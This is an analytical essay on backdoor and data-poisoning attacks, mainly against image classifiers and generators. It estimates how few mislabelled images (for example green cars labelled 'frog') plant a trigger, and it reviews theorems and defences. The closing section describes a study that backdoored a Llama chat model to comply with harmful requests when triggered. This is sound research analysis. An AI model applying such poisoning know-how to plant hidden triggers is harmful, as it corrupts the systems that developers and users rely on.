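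The choice of target is a more serious problem. In several of the tests, including the one with smaller budgets, "airplane" was both the target label and one of the trigger concepts. A clean network would also label most of the pictures with that trigger "airplane". "Engine" raises a similar doubt, since the CIFAR-10 pictures that score highest for it may well include many planes. The tests lack a comparison with how often a clean network gives the target label to the same pictures.

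It is also unclear what some of the triggers were. CIFAR-10 contains images of animals and vehicles, yet "oven" and "air-conditioner" worked as well as the other concepts. Very few of the 500 images with the highest "oven" score can have shown an oven. The network probably learned some other feature that these images share, so adding a real oven to an image might not trigger the backdoor. The "snow" score is more likely to match what a person sees.

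Researchers have since used natural triggers in models that write text about pictures, where the attacker can choose any text as the wrong output instead of picking from a list of labels. In *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (2025), a chosen concept in the picture makes the model insert a fixed phrase into its caption, or answer a question about the picture with "banana". *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (2025) plants semantic triggers through poisoned data alone, without altering the image encoder or the loss function.

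### How many pictures a concept has

A dataset of hundreds of millions of pictures can still contain relatively few of any particular thing. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) exploits this to attack image generators, which produce pictures from text instead of assigning labels to pictures. When a user types a word such as "dog", the poisoned model draws a cat. The researchers intended the attack partly to help artists deter companies from training on their work without permission.

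The researchers counted how often nouns occur in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a dataset of 600 million pictures. More than 92% of the nouns each appeared with less than 0.04% of the pictures. "Dragon" appeared with 0.049% and "alien" with 0.0087%, but even that smaller share is about 52,000 pictures. The paper's statement that a concept typically has "on the order of thousands" of training samples fits the smaller dataset the researchers used for their own model better than it fits LAION.

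That model was trained from scratch on 1 million captioned pictures, with an average of 2,260 related to each concept under attack. The simplest version of the attack paired captions about one thing with pictures of another. Human raters judged that 82% of the model's pictures did not match the prompt with 500 such pairs in the training data, and 98% with 1,000. An automatic classifier gave 77% and 92%. The relative poisoning rates were about 0.22 and 0.44, so correct examples still outnumbered false ones by more than two to one.

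Shan and colleagues then altered the pixels of the poisoned pictures, so that a picture captioned "dog" looked like a dog to people but resembled a cat in the generator's internal representation. About 100 of these were enough for a successful attack. The number needed for 90% success stayed at about 2% of the number of clean pictures related to the concept.

Three larger generators seemed just as vulnerable, although they had already learned each concept from an average of 986,000 related pictures. The simple attack succeeded 85% of the time with 750 mislabelled pairs. The researchers added these to 100,000 new pairs and trained the finished models further on the combined set. If the concepts were as common in the new data as in the old, each had only about 160 related clean pictures there, and the poison outnumbered them by more than four to one. The experiment is therefore good evidence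 that further training can override what a model learned earlier, but it doesn't show that 750 mislabelled pictures could outweigh about a million clean ones in a single dataset.

Poisoning one concept also affected related ones, such as dragons when the target was "fantasy art". Rarer concepts were easier to corrupt, and the number of pictures of related things predicted the difficulty better than the frequency of the word alone. Rose and colleagues found something similar in linear classifiers, where correctly labelled points in neighbouring groups counteracted the poison.

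These success rates are not comparable with those for attribute backdoors, because any picture that failed to show the requested concept counted as a successful attack. The measure is closer to target damage, but it doesn't subtract the clean models' failure rates, which were below 8%.

Counting words in captions could also make an image attribute look rarer than it is. An image generator learns to link words to pictures, so pictures whose captions never mention dragons have little effect on what it draws for "dragon". But a classifier can learn from a car's green paint even if the label doesn't mention it, and a search for "green" would miss most photographs of green cars labeled "car".

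## How attribute backdoors relate to subpopulation and targeted poisoning

A photograph of a green car labelled "frog" fits several rules. A network that trains on it could learn to answer "frog" for green cars, for anything green, or for that photograph alone. Each rule has its own filter function:

F(x) = 1 if x shows a green car

F(x) = 1 if x shows anything green

F(x) = 1 if x is one of the poisoned photographs

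All of these equal 1 on every poisoned photograph, so the false labels alone don't determine which rule the network will learn. The name of the attack also depends on which rule is chosen.

An attribute backdoor that uses the green-car filter and a single wrong label is subpopulation poisoning with a target label. Jagielski and colleagues define their attack by error alone, but they note that the definition can easily be modified to require a specific label for members of the group. They also describe the 2018 green-car attack as similar to their own attacks on annotated groups. Sun and colleagues, who start from backdoors, describe the same kind of attack and call it "double-targeted" because it has one victim class (cars) and one target label (frog). The two literatures differ mainly in their metrics. Papers on subpopulations usually report target damage, while papers on backdoors report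 the attack success rate.

If the filter covers anything green, the backdoor works across classes, as a pattern backdoor does. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov define backdoors with a predicate Bd(x), which equals 1 when an input has the backdoor feature and is therefore a filter function. "Anything green" is too common to be a good natural trigger, since plenty of CIFAR-10's frogs are green and many of its deer and horses stand on grass. The jeans backdoor of Wenger and colleagues is more practical, because it gave guitars, motorcycles and horses the same target label whenever jeans were in the picture.

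Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's definition also allows the wrong label to depend on the correct one. It therefore covers the attack by Gupta and colleagues, which has no single target label because it swaps "male" and "female" within a group of faces.

When a filter selects only pictures on a list, the attack is targeted poisoning, which can succeed without changing how the network classifies new pictures. Formally, this is also a subpopulation attack. Jagielski and colleagues define a subpopulation as a set of points that are close together under some distance function, and they allow a function that is 0 within a group and 1 between groups, so any set of images qualifies. Telling the attacks apart therefore requires checking which new pictures the network gets wrong.

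### Four sets of test pictures

Suppose a network has been trained on green cars labelled "frog". A tester could measure how often it labels unseen green cars, green trucks, red cars and the poisoned photographs as "frog", then subtract a clean network's rate for each group.

| What the network learned | Unseen green cars | Green trucks | Red cars | Poisoned photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The particular pictures | Low | Low | Low | High |
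| The conjunction "car and green" | High | Low | Low | High |
| The attribute "green" | High | High | Low | High |
| Leakage from green cars to all cars | High | Low | High | High |

A low rate on the poisoned photographs would mean that the network never learned the false labels in the first place.

Real results would probably fall between these rows. For example, error rates might be 100% on the poisoned photographs, 80% on unseen green cars, 30% on green trucks and 1% on red cars. The drop from 100% to 80% suggests some memorizing. Green paint alone causes some of the errors, since the model also misclassifies green trucks, but a car's shape makes errors much more likely. The backdoor hardly affects cars of other colors.

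CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training cars, and only about 35 of them seem to be green. Nearly all the others are correctly labelled, so the network should still recognise most red cars. Green trucks should be more at risk of being classified as frogs, because the training set probably contains few of them, while its thousands of real frog pictures, many of them green, strengthen the link between green and "frog". If units for "green" and "wheels" jointly produce "frog", as Sun and colleagues suggest, that also puts green trucks at risk.

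A network doesn't need a dedicated unit for green cars to learn the conjunction. Take the score for "frog" minus the score for the correct class, and suppose it starts at −5 and rises by 3 for green paint and by 3 for the shape of a car:

green car: −5 + 3 + 3 = +1, so the answer is "frog"

green truck: −5 + 3 = −2, so the answer is "truck"

red car: −5 + 3 = −2, so the answer is "car"

The network classifies the truck and the red car correctly, but by a smaller margin than before, and it could misclassify a picture with a little more green in it. This partial leakage would show up in a comparison of scores but not in a count of wrong answers.

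### Which tests researchers ran

Nearly all the evidence on green cars and similar attributes comes from tests on unseen pictures that contain the full trigger. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used three photographs per attribute, and later federated studies used only slightly more. *PRECAD* (2021) found four cars with striped walls in CIFAR-10's test set and measured success on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of them. *Backdoor Defense in Federated Learning Using Differential Testing and Outlier Detection* (2022) held out 15 of the original 63 photographs, covering all three attributes. Even if an attack succeeded on every photograph, four independent photographs would rule out only true success rates below about 47%, and 15 would rule out only those below about 82%. A simple remedy would be to download more photographs of green cars and green trucks from the web, as Wang and colleagues did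 for Southwest planes.

Neither Bagdasaryan and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues report results for red cars or green trucks, and overall accuracy is too coarse to show how a model performs on them. If ten of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images were green trucks, misclassifying all ten would lower overall accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point.

The published numbers do, though, allow a rough version of the green-truck test for two of Sun and colleagues' other attacks. These attacks used MNIST-M, which puts handwritten digits on random patches of colour photographs, so a given background should be about equally common behind every digit. One attack labelled 8s on blue as "3". The success rates imply that the test set has about 59 blue 8s. If it has about 1,000 pictures of each digit, as MNIST's does, there should be roughly 470 more blue pictures among the eight digits other than 8 and 3. If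 blue alone had been enough to produce "3", accuracy would have fallen by almost 5 points. It fell by about one, so the network must have learned something closer to the combination of 8 and blue.

The other attack, which labelled 2s on black backgrounds as "3", seems to have made black backgrounds a trigger for digits in general. The success rates suggest that there were about 43 pictures of 2s on black, so the other digits should include around 340 pictures with black backgrounds. Misreading all of those would lower accuracy by 3.4 points, and the poisoned network was about 4 points less accurate than the clean one. The repair experiments also fit this explanation. Four methods that removed most or all of the backdoor raised the network's accuracy by 1.1 to 3.4 points, while two that left it largely in place lowered accuracy by about a point. However, a poorly trained network might also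 have improved with further training, so counting how many 4s and 7s on black backgrounds the network misreads would be much better evidence.

SODA, Sun and colleagues' detector, depends on partial leakage because its search for the victim class is essentially the red-car test applied to scores instead of predicted labels. If a network learned a perfect conjunction, with no leakage, this search would find nothing.

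Dao and colleagues came closest to a full set of tests in their work on accessories. Their trigger was one particular person wearing one particular accessory. They also tested images that matched only the person or only the accessory, and some of these set off the backdoor. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a similar test on image generators, where the trigger is the meaning of a whole prompt. It used nine types of incomplete trigger with 100 prompts each. Prompts less similar in meaning to the full trigger generally set off the backdoor less often, so the network relied on the combination, although some incomplete triggers still worked.

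Jagielski and colleagues report collateral damage as one average over everything outside the group, in which a handful of green trucks would also disappear.

### Planted behaviour or mislabelled minority data

If the green-car attack is a subpopulation attack, the case for still calling it a backdoor is that the attacker can choose almost any feature and almost any wrong label. Someone looking for an ordinary weakness has to find it in a trained network and accept whatever error the network makes, whereas someone who plants a backdoor knows the trigger and the error before training begins. Every copy of the network will also have the same trigger and error.

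A planted behaviour should also be absent from a network trained on clean data. Berta and colleagues require this in their own experiments. The images that the attacker adds shouldn't activate the attacked class in a clean model more than a random natural picture does, because poisoning would be pointless if they did. An experiment that includes a clean network for comparison can therefore measure the difference between a backdoor and an ordinary confusion.

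The case against the distinction is just as simple. Suppose a faulty labelling script, with no attacker involved, marks the same 35 green cars as frogs. The dataset is identical to the poisoned one, and training depends only on the dataset and some random choices, so the resulting networks will behave the same way on average. Inspecting the images, the labels or the network could not show whether anyone intended the error. The vulnerability is also not unique to attacks. Jagielski and colleagues connect it to fairness research, which had already found that classifiers can treat minority groups differently, and they believe this disparity helps their attack.

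*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) goes further, arguing that most kinds of planted backdoor have natural counterparts in networks trained normally on clean data. It compares these natural backdoors to vulnerabilities in ordinary software. One example is a patch that works as a trigger in a normally trained VGG16. Berta and colleagues also mention natural inputs that act as "unintended" semantic backdoors.

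A shared wrong label can be some evidence that the errors have a common cause. If annotators mislabeled 1% of cars at random and chose evenly among the nine wrong labels, the chance that 35 particular cars would all be labeled "frog" would be (1/900)³⁵, or about 10⁻¹⁰³. But this rules out only independent mistakes, and a broken script could also mislabel all 35 cars the same way. The evidence is weaker still when people might confuse the target label with the right one, as with "truck" in Sun and colleagues' striped-wall attack.

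Secrecy does not distinguish the two cases either, at least for car colours. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) contrasts natural weaknesses, which anyone might exploit, with its own planted backdoors, which work only for someone who holds a secret key. A green-paint trigger requires no key, so anyone who knows about it and has a green car can use it.

Calling a behaviour a "backdoor" means that someone put it into the network deliberately. Whether they did matters to a developer deciding whether to keep buying labels from the same supplier. It makes little difference to the repair, because the network has to be corrected to label green cars properly whether the error was deliberate or accidental.

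### When a trigger is just another feature

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) bases an argument about detection on this difficulty. Many defences treat poisoned images as outliers, an idea from robust statistics. Methods in that field rely on assumptions about the clean data, for instance that they follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, but hardly any such description exists for photographs. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that without one, a trigger can't be distinguished from a feature that was already in the data, so a defence has to assume something about the clean data or about the attack.

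The researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto some of ImageNet's cats and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to other pictures then made the network more likely to predict "cat". The training images were at least somewhat realistic, every label was correct, and a detector would need some basis for singling out hats. Unaltered ImageNet also contains a trigger of this kind. Adding a small tennis ball to another picture can make a network classify it as "tennis ball", and earlier researchers had found that antlers do the same for "deer" on CIFAR-10. In the hat and tennis-ball tests, the researchers edited the test pictures, so these tests are closer to pattern backdoors than to green cars. The argument is stronger for green cars, because those pictures are not edited.

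Some existing defences rely on assumptions that are doubtful for rare attributes. One family guarantees that a limited number of poisoned images can't change the answer, but only if every feature the network needs appears in more images than the attacker can poison. Khaddaj and colleagues consider this condition unrealistic because many useful features appear in few examples. With about 35 green cars in the training set, an attacker needs to poison only a few dozen images to violate it.

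They propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature, in their definition, is a function that equals 1 for images that have it and 0 for the rest, just like a filter function. Let A(k) be the network's average output on images with the feature after training on exactly k other images with it, where a higher output means more support for the label in the dataset. Then

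strength(k) = A(k + 1) − A(k)

is how much one more example helps. If p training images contain the trigger, the assumption is that its strength, at some chosen fraction of p, exceeds that of every other feature with p examples by at least a fixed margin. The fraction in their experiments was usually one half.

A(0) must be low because a clean network doesn't make the error, and A(p) must be high for the attack to succeed. The output must therefore rise steeply somewhere in between.

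To measure strength, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 for a typical experiment. They used these networks to estimate how much each training image raises or lowers the output on every other image, then searched for groups of images that strongly support one another. They deleted the highest-scoring tenth of the training set, or a fifth in one experiment, and trained again. Across eight attacks, accuracy on images with the trigger rose from 10.7–75.6% to 83.1–85.1%, while accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

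That is a good result, but all eight were pattern attacks that poisoned between 1.5% and 10% of the data. The green-car attack on CIFAR-10 changed perhaps 0.07%, and the assumption seems much less likely to hold at that size.

This reasoning implies that the trigger must be strong at some point, but not that it is stronger than every other feature with the same number of examples. Khaddaj and colleagues give a rare dog breed as an example of a strong feature, because each extra picture quickly improves accuracy on that breed. A dataset with 35 green cars labelled "frog" may also contain 35 pictures of an unusual aircraft that the network can learn to recognise only from those pictures. The green cars may be the stronger feature, because the network starts out confident that they are cars and its predictions must change more. But the difference in strength could be small, and the guarantee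 requires a clear margin.

Correctly labelled green cars weaken the trigger further. Suppose a fraction q of all the green cars in training carry the false label, each green car raises the output on others with the same label by one unit, and each lowers it by one unit on those with the other label. The average effect of one more green car is then

q² + (1 − q)² − 2q(1 − q) = (2q − 1)²

If the attacker relabelled every green car, q is 1 and the strength is one unit. With 60 false labels and 30 correct ones, q is two thirds and the strength drops to a ninth of a unit. With equal numbers of false and correct labels, the strength is zero, even though a large network can suffer heavy damage at that rate, as VGG-16 did in Jagielski and colleagues' experiments. The detector may do better than this calculation suggests, because it searches for groups of images and could pick out the 60 falsely labelled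 images without the 30 correctly labelled ones.

The strength also has to be large at the chosen fraction of the data, and in one of the eight experiments it wasn't. That experiment poisoned 5% of the data, and training on half the data already included enough poison for the full effect. Further poisoned examples added nothing, so the measured strength was close to zero. The estimated strengths separated poisoned from clean images with a score of only 60.9% (50% is chance), compared with 97% or more in the other seven experiments. Training on 30% of the data instead of half raised the score to 99.3%. The researchers could diagnose the problem because they knew which images they had poisoned.

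Deleting a tenth of CIFAR-10 to remove 35 green cars would also delete at least 4,965 other images. If the detector tends to flag images with strong, rare features, many of those other images could come from small, correctly labelled groups, such as the unusual aircraft. Khaddaj and colleagues report only overall accuracy on clean images, so their results don't show which groups account for the drop of 1.6 to 3.3 points.

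One answer to the worry that another feature may be stronger than the trigger is that such a feature would make a better backdoor, so a defender has no reason to look for the weaker one first. This makes sense for someone who wants to know how a network could be manipulated, but it is less helpful to a developer who wants correct answers, because the green cars are mislabeled and the rare dogs are not.

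More recent work supports the view that clean data already contain usable triggers. In *Statistical Adversaries*, Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski (2026) searched ImageNet for patterns strongly linked to particular labels and used statistical controls to discard chance correlations. The remaining patterns changed model outputs predictably, had more specific effects than general image corruption, and worked on networks of different designs. Since nobody had poisoned the data, the researchers attribute some vulnerabilities to the dataset rather than to individual networks. They recommend that audits treat such patterns as a security problem as well as a source of bias.

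Unlike a natural trigger such as a green car, these signals require someone to alter the image, as with a pattern backdoor. Mandal and colleagues compute them as directions from the statistics of each class and apply them to images as small changes. The signals also tended to move the intended label up the network's ranking without consistently making it the top answer. The experiment is good evidence that a network can have trigger-like weaknesses without an attacker, but it doesn't establish that clean datasets produce errors as reliable as labeling nearly every green car "frog".

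## How many poisoned images are needed in centralized training

Published experiments on attribute backdoors in pooled data use different triggers, networks and measures of success, and many omit a figure needed for comparison, so they don't establish a single number of poisoned images needed. The table below lists results for natural attributes and groups, followed by one attack on an image generator and three on pictures chosen in advance. In the last column, a plain percentage is an attack success rate, and "damage" is target damage in percentage points. The rate α is undefined where no correctly labelled image with the attribute remained.

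| Attribute or group | Source | Training images | Poisoned images | Share | α | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green cars | Sun and colleagues | 50,000 | Not reported (perhaps 35) | Not reported (perhaps 0.07%) | Undefined | 100% |
| 8s on a blue background | Sun and colleagues | 149,000 including test images | Not reported | Not reported | Undefined | 98% |
| Jeans in photographs of other objects | Wenger and colleagues (2022) | About 3,100 or more | About 600 or more | 20% | Undefined | 68% |
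| Concepts scored by CLIP | Hu and colleagues | 50,000 | 500 | 1% | Undefined | 100% |
| Concepts scored by CLIP, smaller budget | Hu and colleagues | 50,000 | 50 | 0.1% | Undefined | 100% |
| Real sunglasses, two of five wearers | Chen and colleagues | About 600,000 | 40 | 0.007% | Not reported | All photographs |
| Real sunglasses, the other three wearers | Chen and colleagues | About 600,000 | 200 | 0.03% | Not reported | Some failures for each |
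| Real sunglasses, ten volunteers | Wenger and colleagues (2020) | About 570 | About 143 | 25% | Undefined | 94–100% |
| Real sunglasses on one person, correct labels | Dao and colleagues | About 10,300 | 30 | 0.29% | Not reported | 95–99% |
| Worst-hit cluster in CIFAR-10 | Jagielski and colleagues | 25,000 | 126 | 0.5% | 1 | 74 points of damage |
| Ten worst-hit clusters in CIFAR-10 | Jagielski and colleagues | 25,000 | About 176 each | 0.7% | 1 | 52 points of damage |
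| Worst-hit cluster of faces | Jagielski and colleagues | 7,000 | 29 | 0.4% | 1 | 50 points of damage |
| Five worst-hit named groups of faces | Jagielski and colleagues | 7,000 | Not reported | Not reported | 2 | 19 points of damage |
| Smallest named group in CelebA | Gupta and colleagues | 162,770 | 151 | 0.09% | 2 | About 9 points of damage (average for the smallest groups) |
| X-ray patients aged 0 to 20 | Kulkarni and colleagues | About 18,500 | Not reported | Not reported | 3, counting only pneumonia images | Missed 5 points more often than patients overall |
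| One concept in an image generator | Shan and colleagues | 1 million | 500 | 0.05% | 0.22 | 82% wrong pictures |
| 30 known pictures from one cluster | Jagielski and colleagues | 50,000 | 500 | 1% | Not applicable | 13% misclassified |
| One known picture | Geiping and colleagues | 50,000 | 500 | 1% | Not applicable | 90% |
| One known picture, model trained on captions | Carlini and Terzis | 3 million | 3 | 0.0001% | Not applicable | 40% |

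Few of these budgets are minimums. Most are amounts that researchers chose in advance, and a smaller amount might have worked too.

For the attributes and groups, the known counts of poisoned images range from 29 to roughly 600, a factor of about 20. The shares range from 0.007% to 25%, a factor of more than 3,000. Both extreme shares come from sunglasses and mainly reflect the size of the datasets. Without the dataset size, a share is therefore a poor measure of the work an attacker has to do. But the narrower range of counts is only weak evidence that the count determines success, because the researchers chose the counts.

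The gaps in the α column are a bigger problem. Wherever a natural attribute reached a success rate near 100%, either no correctly labelled examples remained or the paper doesn't report how many did. Where α is known, the damage was well short of complete, although damage and success are different measures. None of these studies added falsely labelled green cars to a dataset that kept its correctly labelled ones, so an estimate for that attack has to rely on theory.

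### Why rare groups should be cheap

Jagielski and colleagues proved a theorem about learners that decide group by group. Suppose that the training images fall into k separate groups and that there are two possible labels. The learner gives each group one label, chosen to minimise errors, and looks only at the labels of that group's own training images. In practice, it takes a majority vote within each group. For a training set of N images, the theorem has two parts:

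for at least one group, N/k poisoned images are enough

for the smallest group, fewer than 2wN are enough, with probability at least 1 − exp(−wN/2)

Here w is the smallest group's weight, or its share of the distribution the training images come from. "Enough" means the learner has less than a 50% chance of giving the same answers as before.

The proof of the first part is short. The groups can't all be larger than average, so the smallest has at most N/k images. The attacker adds a copy of each one with the opposite label. The group now has equal numbers of true and false labels, and nothing in the data shows which half is genuine. (An exact tie strictly leaves the learner an even chance, so an attacker who wants to win the vote should add one more image.)

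The second part covers an attacker who knows how common the group is but hasn't seen the training set. The expected number of members is wN, and the actual number very rarely reaches twice that. When the groups are uneven, this part gives a much smaller budget than the first. In an example from the paper with 1,000 data points, five groups and a smallest weight of 1%, the first part gives a budget of 200 and the second gives 20.

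CIFAR-10 has about 30 green cars among its 50,000 training images. If that is the expected number, w is 0.0006 and wN is 30. Fewer than 60 poisoned images, or 0.12% of the dataset, would then be enough with probability at least 1 − e⁻¹⁵, so the chance that the group is too big for the budget is at most about one in 3 million. Gupta and colleagues use a more standard form of the same probability bound, which would replace the 2 in the exponent with a 3 and raise that figure to one in 22,000, but the difference hardly matters here. If the training set held exactly 30 green cars, 31 poisoned images would be enough, because they would outnumber the real ones.

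The argument applies to any group, though the smallest group needs the fewest poisoned images. Gupta and colleagues proved a version for relabelling that covers every group. Their proof assumes that the attacker relabels just over half of the group's members, or 16 in a group of 30 green cars.

These budgets are small because the attacker concentrates the false labels. If a careless annotator scattered 60 wrong labels at random over 50,000 images, a group of 30 images would receive an average of 0.04 wrong labels.

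The idea that learners decide locally comes from Vitaly Feldman, who used it in 2020 to explain why successful models memorise some of their training data. In Gupta and colleagues' summary, real data consist of many groups, with a long tail of rare ones, and many of the rare groups have only one example in the training set. A learner must classify such groups correctly to reach the lowest possible error, and the single example may be its only evidence about the label. It therefore has to memorise that label, even though the label could be wrong. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later found pairs of closely related training and test images in real datasets where memorising the training image helped a network classify the test image.

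A poisoner exploits the same ability that lets a network learn a rare group from a few images. A network that ignored 30 surprising labels would resist the green-car attack, but it might also fail to learn a rare breed of dog from 30 photographs. Feldman showed that nearest-neighbour methods, mixture models and linear models with more parameters than they need all base each prediction mainly on similar training examples. He suggested, based on experiments, that neural networks do the same, but he did not prove it.

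### Why real networks did worse than the theorem

A learner that followed the majority in each group would suffer no damage below α = 1 and almost total damage above it. Damage rose more gradually in the networks that Jagielski and colleagues tested. The table gives target damage in percentage points, averaged over the ten worst-hit clusters for each network.

| Learner | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
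|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote in each group | 0 | About 50 | Nearly 100 |
| VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 | 20.6 | 51.8 | 51.1 |
| VGG-16 on faces, all layers trained | 21.8 | 32.9 | 40.5 |
| BERT (a language model) on film reviews | 2.4 | 8.0 | 20.6 |

At α = 2, the attacks did much less damage than the theorem predicts, and no group dropped to zero accuracy. At α = 0.5, the networks were more fragile than a majority vote would be. The theorem therefore errs in both directions for these networks, even if it gets the rough size of the budget right.

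One reason is that the theorem's learner is given each image's group, while a real network has to infer it. Results from Gupta and colleagues suggest that this matters. For groups that made up about 3% of the training set, the damage to the largest model reached about 80 points on census data, 35 on internet comments and 25 on CelebA's photographs. A majority vote would work the same way on all three datasets, but CelebA is the only one where the networks had to infer the group's attributes from pixels.

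Labels outside the group also influence a real network. For example, correctly labelled red cars are evidence about green ones, but the theorem's learner ignores this evidence by assumption. Some clusters also contain images of more than one class, so a single false label can't be wrong for every member.

The CelebA results are the hardest to reconcile with the claim that rare groups can be poisoned with few images. The smallest group had 226 training images, so 114 false labels should have been enough. Gupta and colleagues relabelled up to 181 (α = 4), yet accuracy on the smallest groups fell by only 9 points on average. The way they reversed labels within mixed groups may explain part of this, but small groups also lost less accuracy than large ones in their comment data, where each group had one correct label. At α = 2, a group of 314 comments lost 48 points on average and a group of 5,541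 lost 79.

That comparison changes when the budget is measured as a number of comments. The attacker relabelled about 209 comments in the smaller group and 3,694 in the larger one, so each relabelled comment did far more damage in the smaller group. A small group can need a higher α than a large one but fewer poisoned images. Below some size, however, the network may not learn the group at all, in which case the number of images needed no longer matters.

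The theorem rules out only purely algorithmic defences for learners of this kind. A varied and carefully annotated validation set could still reveal an attack, as Jagielski and colleagues note, but someone would have to think of including green cars in it.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, approached the budget from the defender's side. They asked how much poison the best possible learner could withstand, and proposed that the answer depends on how much clean data the task requires:

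tolerable poison = Θ(N/n)

N is the size of the training set, n is the number of clean examples that the most data-efficient learner needs for an accurate prediction, and Θ means "up to a constant factor". Intuitively, when about N/n images are poisoned, a random sample of n images will contain about one of them, so a learner can no longer rely on getting a clean sample large enough to learn from.

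The formal version concerns one test input at a time. Let n be the smallest number of clean examples that some learner needs to classify that input correctly with a fixed probability. Then an attacker who changes about N/n examples on average can reduce any learner to guessing on that input. This attacker is strong because it knows the distribution of the clean data and can remove examples as well as insert them. Relabelling an image counts as two changes, one removal and one insertion.

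Wang, Levine and Feizi proved the conjecture in three simplified settings:

| Setting | Clean examples needed | Poison that defeats any learner |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect feature extractor has already sorted the inputs into k classes, and the learner only has to match classes to labels | Order of k | Order of N/k |
| There are m possible inputs with unrelated labels, so the learner has to memorise each one | Order of m | Order of N/m |
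| Each of k classes is a round, bell-shaped cloud of points | Order of k/Δ | Order of ΔN/k |

In the last row, Δ is larger when the test point is much closer to the centre of its own class than to the next one.

Green cars could fall under either of the first two settings. Suppose the network has to learn them as a separate case, like one input among many with unrelated labels. One image in 1,667 shows a green car, so n is of the order of 1,667, and N/n is about 50,000/1,667, or 30. This estimate agrees with the group-by-group theorem, though the constant factor could raise or lower it.

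But a network can also learn about green cars from red ones. If a feature extractor grouped all cars together regardless of colour, the learner would only have to match ten classes to ten labels. Then n would be about 10 and N/n about 5,000, which is the number of car images in CIFAR-10. A network trained on greyscale pictures would be closer to this case, because it would have trouble telling the 30 green cars from the rest.

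The apparent success of about 35 relabelled green cars doesn't contradict the higher figure of 5,000, because the conjecture describes the best learner available and Sun and colleagues trained theirs in the usual way. For ordinary training, 30 looks like the better guide, and the gap between 30 and 5,000 suggests how much a defence might help.

Deep Partition Aggregation, an earlier defence by Levine and Feizi, shows where such a gain could come from. It splits the training set into parts, trains a separate network on each part and takes a vote. An added image can affect only one network. With 250 parts, 60 added images can change at most 60 votes, so an answer is safe if it leads by more than 120. But each network learns from only 200 of CIFAR-10's images. If the conjecture is true and the method's networks learn as efficiently as possible, no defence can beat it by more than a constant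 factor.

The paper's experiments support the link between efficient learning and robustness. Better data augmentation, which randomly varies the training images, let the networks reach similar accuracy with fewer images. The defence could then split the training set into more parts, and the amount of poison it provably withstood roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on German traffic signs.

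The conjecture allows a different set of poisoned images for each test input. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that this may overstate the power of an attacker who must use one set to cause errors on many inputs. This objection is strongest for attacks on overall accuracy and probably matters less for green cars, since the same poisoned images should affect most of them.

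### Spare capacity

Neither result explains why a network can learn a false rule and still get everything else right. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, studied this for patterns that an attacker adds to an input. Consider a simple classifier with two labels whose score is

score(x) = a · u(x) + b · p(x)

where u(x) stands for the ordinary features, p(x) is 1 if the image has the patch and 0 otherwise, and a positive score means the target label. Clean images never have the patch, so b can take any value without changing a single answer on them. Training on patched images with the target label makes b large, and the patch then overrides the ordinary features.

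Manoj and Blum generalise this with memorization capacity, the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs to which a type of classifier can assign arbitrary labels while still agreeing with the correct classifier on clean data. They prove that a backdoor of the kind they define is possible if and only if this capacity is at least one for the patched inputs. If the capacity is k, an attacker can plant k backdoors at once.

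In one of their examples, the clean data occupy only s of the d dimensions available to a linear classifier, and the memorization capacity is at least d − s because each unused dimension leaves room for a trigger. In another, the clean data fill a solid convex region and the patched inputs must stay inside it, so a linear classifier has no spare capacity. These examples are consistent with the experiments in which larger networks were easier to poison, although those experiments didn't measure memorization capacity.

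Their theorem also gives a sufficient number of poisoned examples, again up to a constant factor:

m = (VC + log(1/δ)) / ε

VC is a standard measure of how flexible the type of classifier is, δ is the allowed chance of failure, and ε is the share of patched inputs on which the backdoor may fail. The size of the clean dataset doesn't appear, so Manoj and Blum point out that poisoned images can be a vanishingly small fraction of the training set, as long as there are enough of them.

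The formula greatly overestimates how many poisoned images real attacks need. Even a linear classifier on CIFAR-10's 3,072 colour values has a VC dimension of about 3,072, so a 90% success rate would require roughly 30,000 poisoned images. The formula matters here because it does not contain N.

Green cars don't quite fit this framework, because they occur in clean data. A classifier that labels them as frogs differs from the correct one on 0.06% of ordinary images, and the definition allows no difference. But if the attacker relabels every green car in the training set, no training image penalises the false rule. Green paint on a car then works much like a patch during training, which may be why the complete relabelling by Sun and colleagues worked so well with so few images.

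### Count or share

Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a language model stayed nearly constant as models and their training data grew. Two effects might have cancelled out, with more clean text diluting the poison while larger models learned more from each poisoned document. To test this, they also trained their two smallest models on half and on twice the usual amount of text. The backdoor was about as strong in each case, so the result doesn't depend entirely on larger models learning faster.

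The fine-tuning experiments, which further trained a finished model, varied the amount of clean data much more widely. The attack trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Its success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

The design of that experiment matters for images because only the amount of unrelated text grew, while the examples closest to the backdoor stayed in a fixed one-to-one ratio with the poison. For each poisoned example, the researchers included one harmful request without the trigger, paired with a refusal. No example paired the trigger with a refusal, so nothing in the data directly contradicted the backdoor. The equivalent for green cars would be to add a million pictures of ships. It wouldn't be surprising if that had little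 effect, but adding a thousand correctly labelled green cars might have a large effect.

A larger dataset normally brings both. If green cars make up a fraction w of the clean data, N images contain wN of them, and this number grows with N. A rough formula for the budget is

m = m₀ + α* · w · N

where m₀ is the number of poisoned images needed to teach the association when nothing contradicts it, and α* is the number of extra poisoned images needed to offset each correctly labelled one. For a patch, w is zero and only the count matters. For a common attribute, the second term dominates and the attacker needs a roughly constant share.

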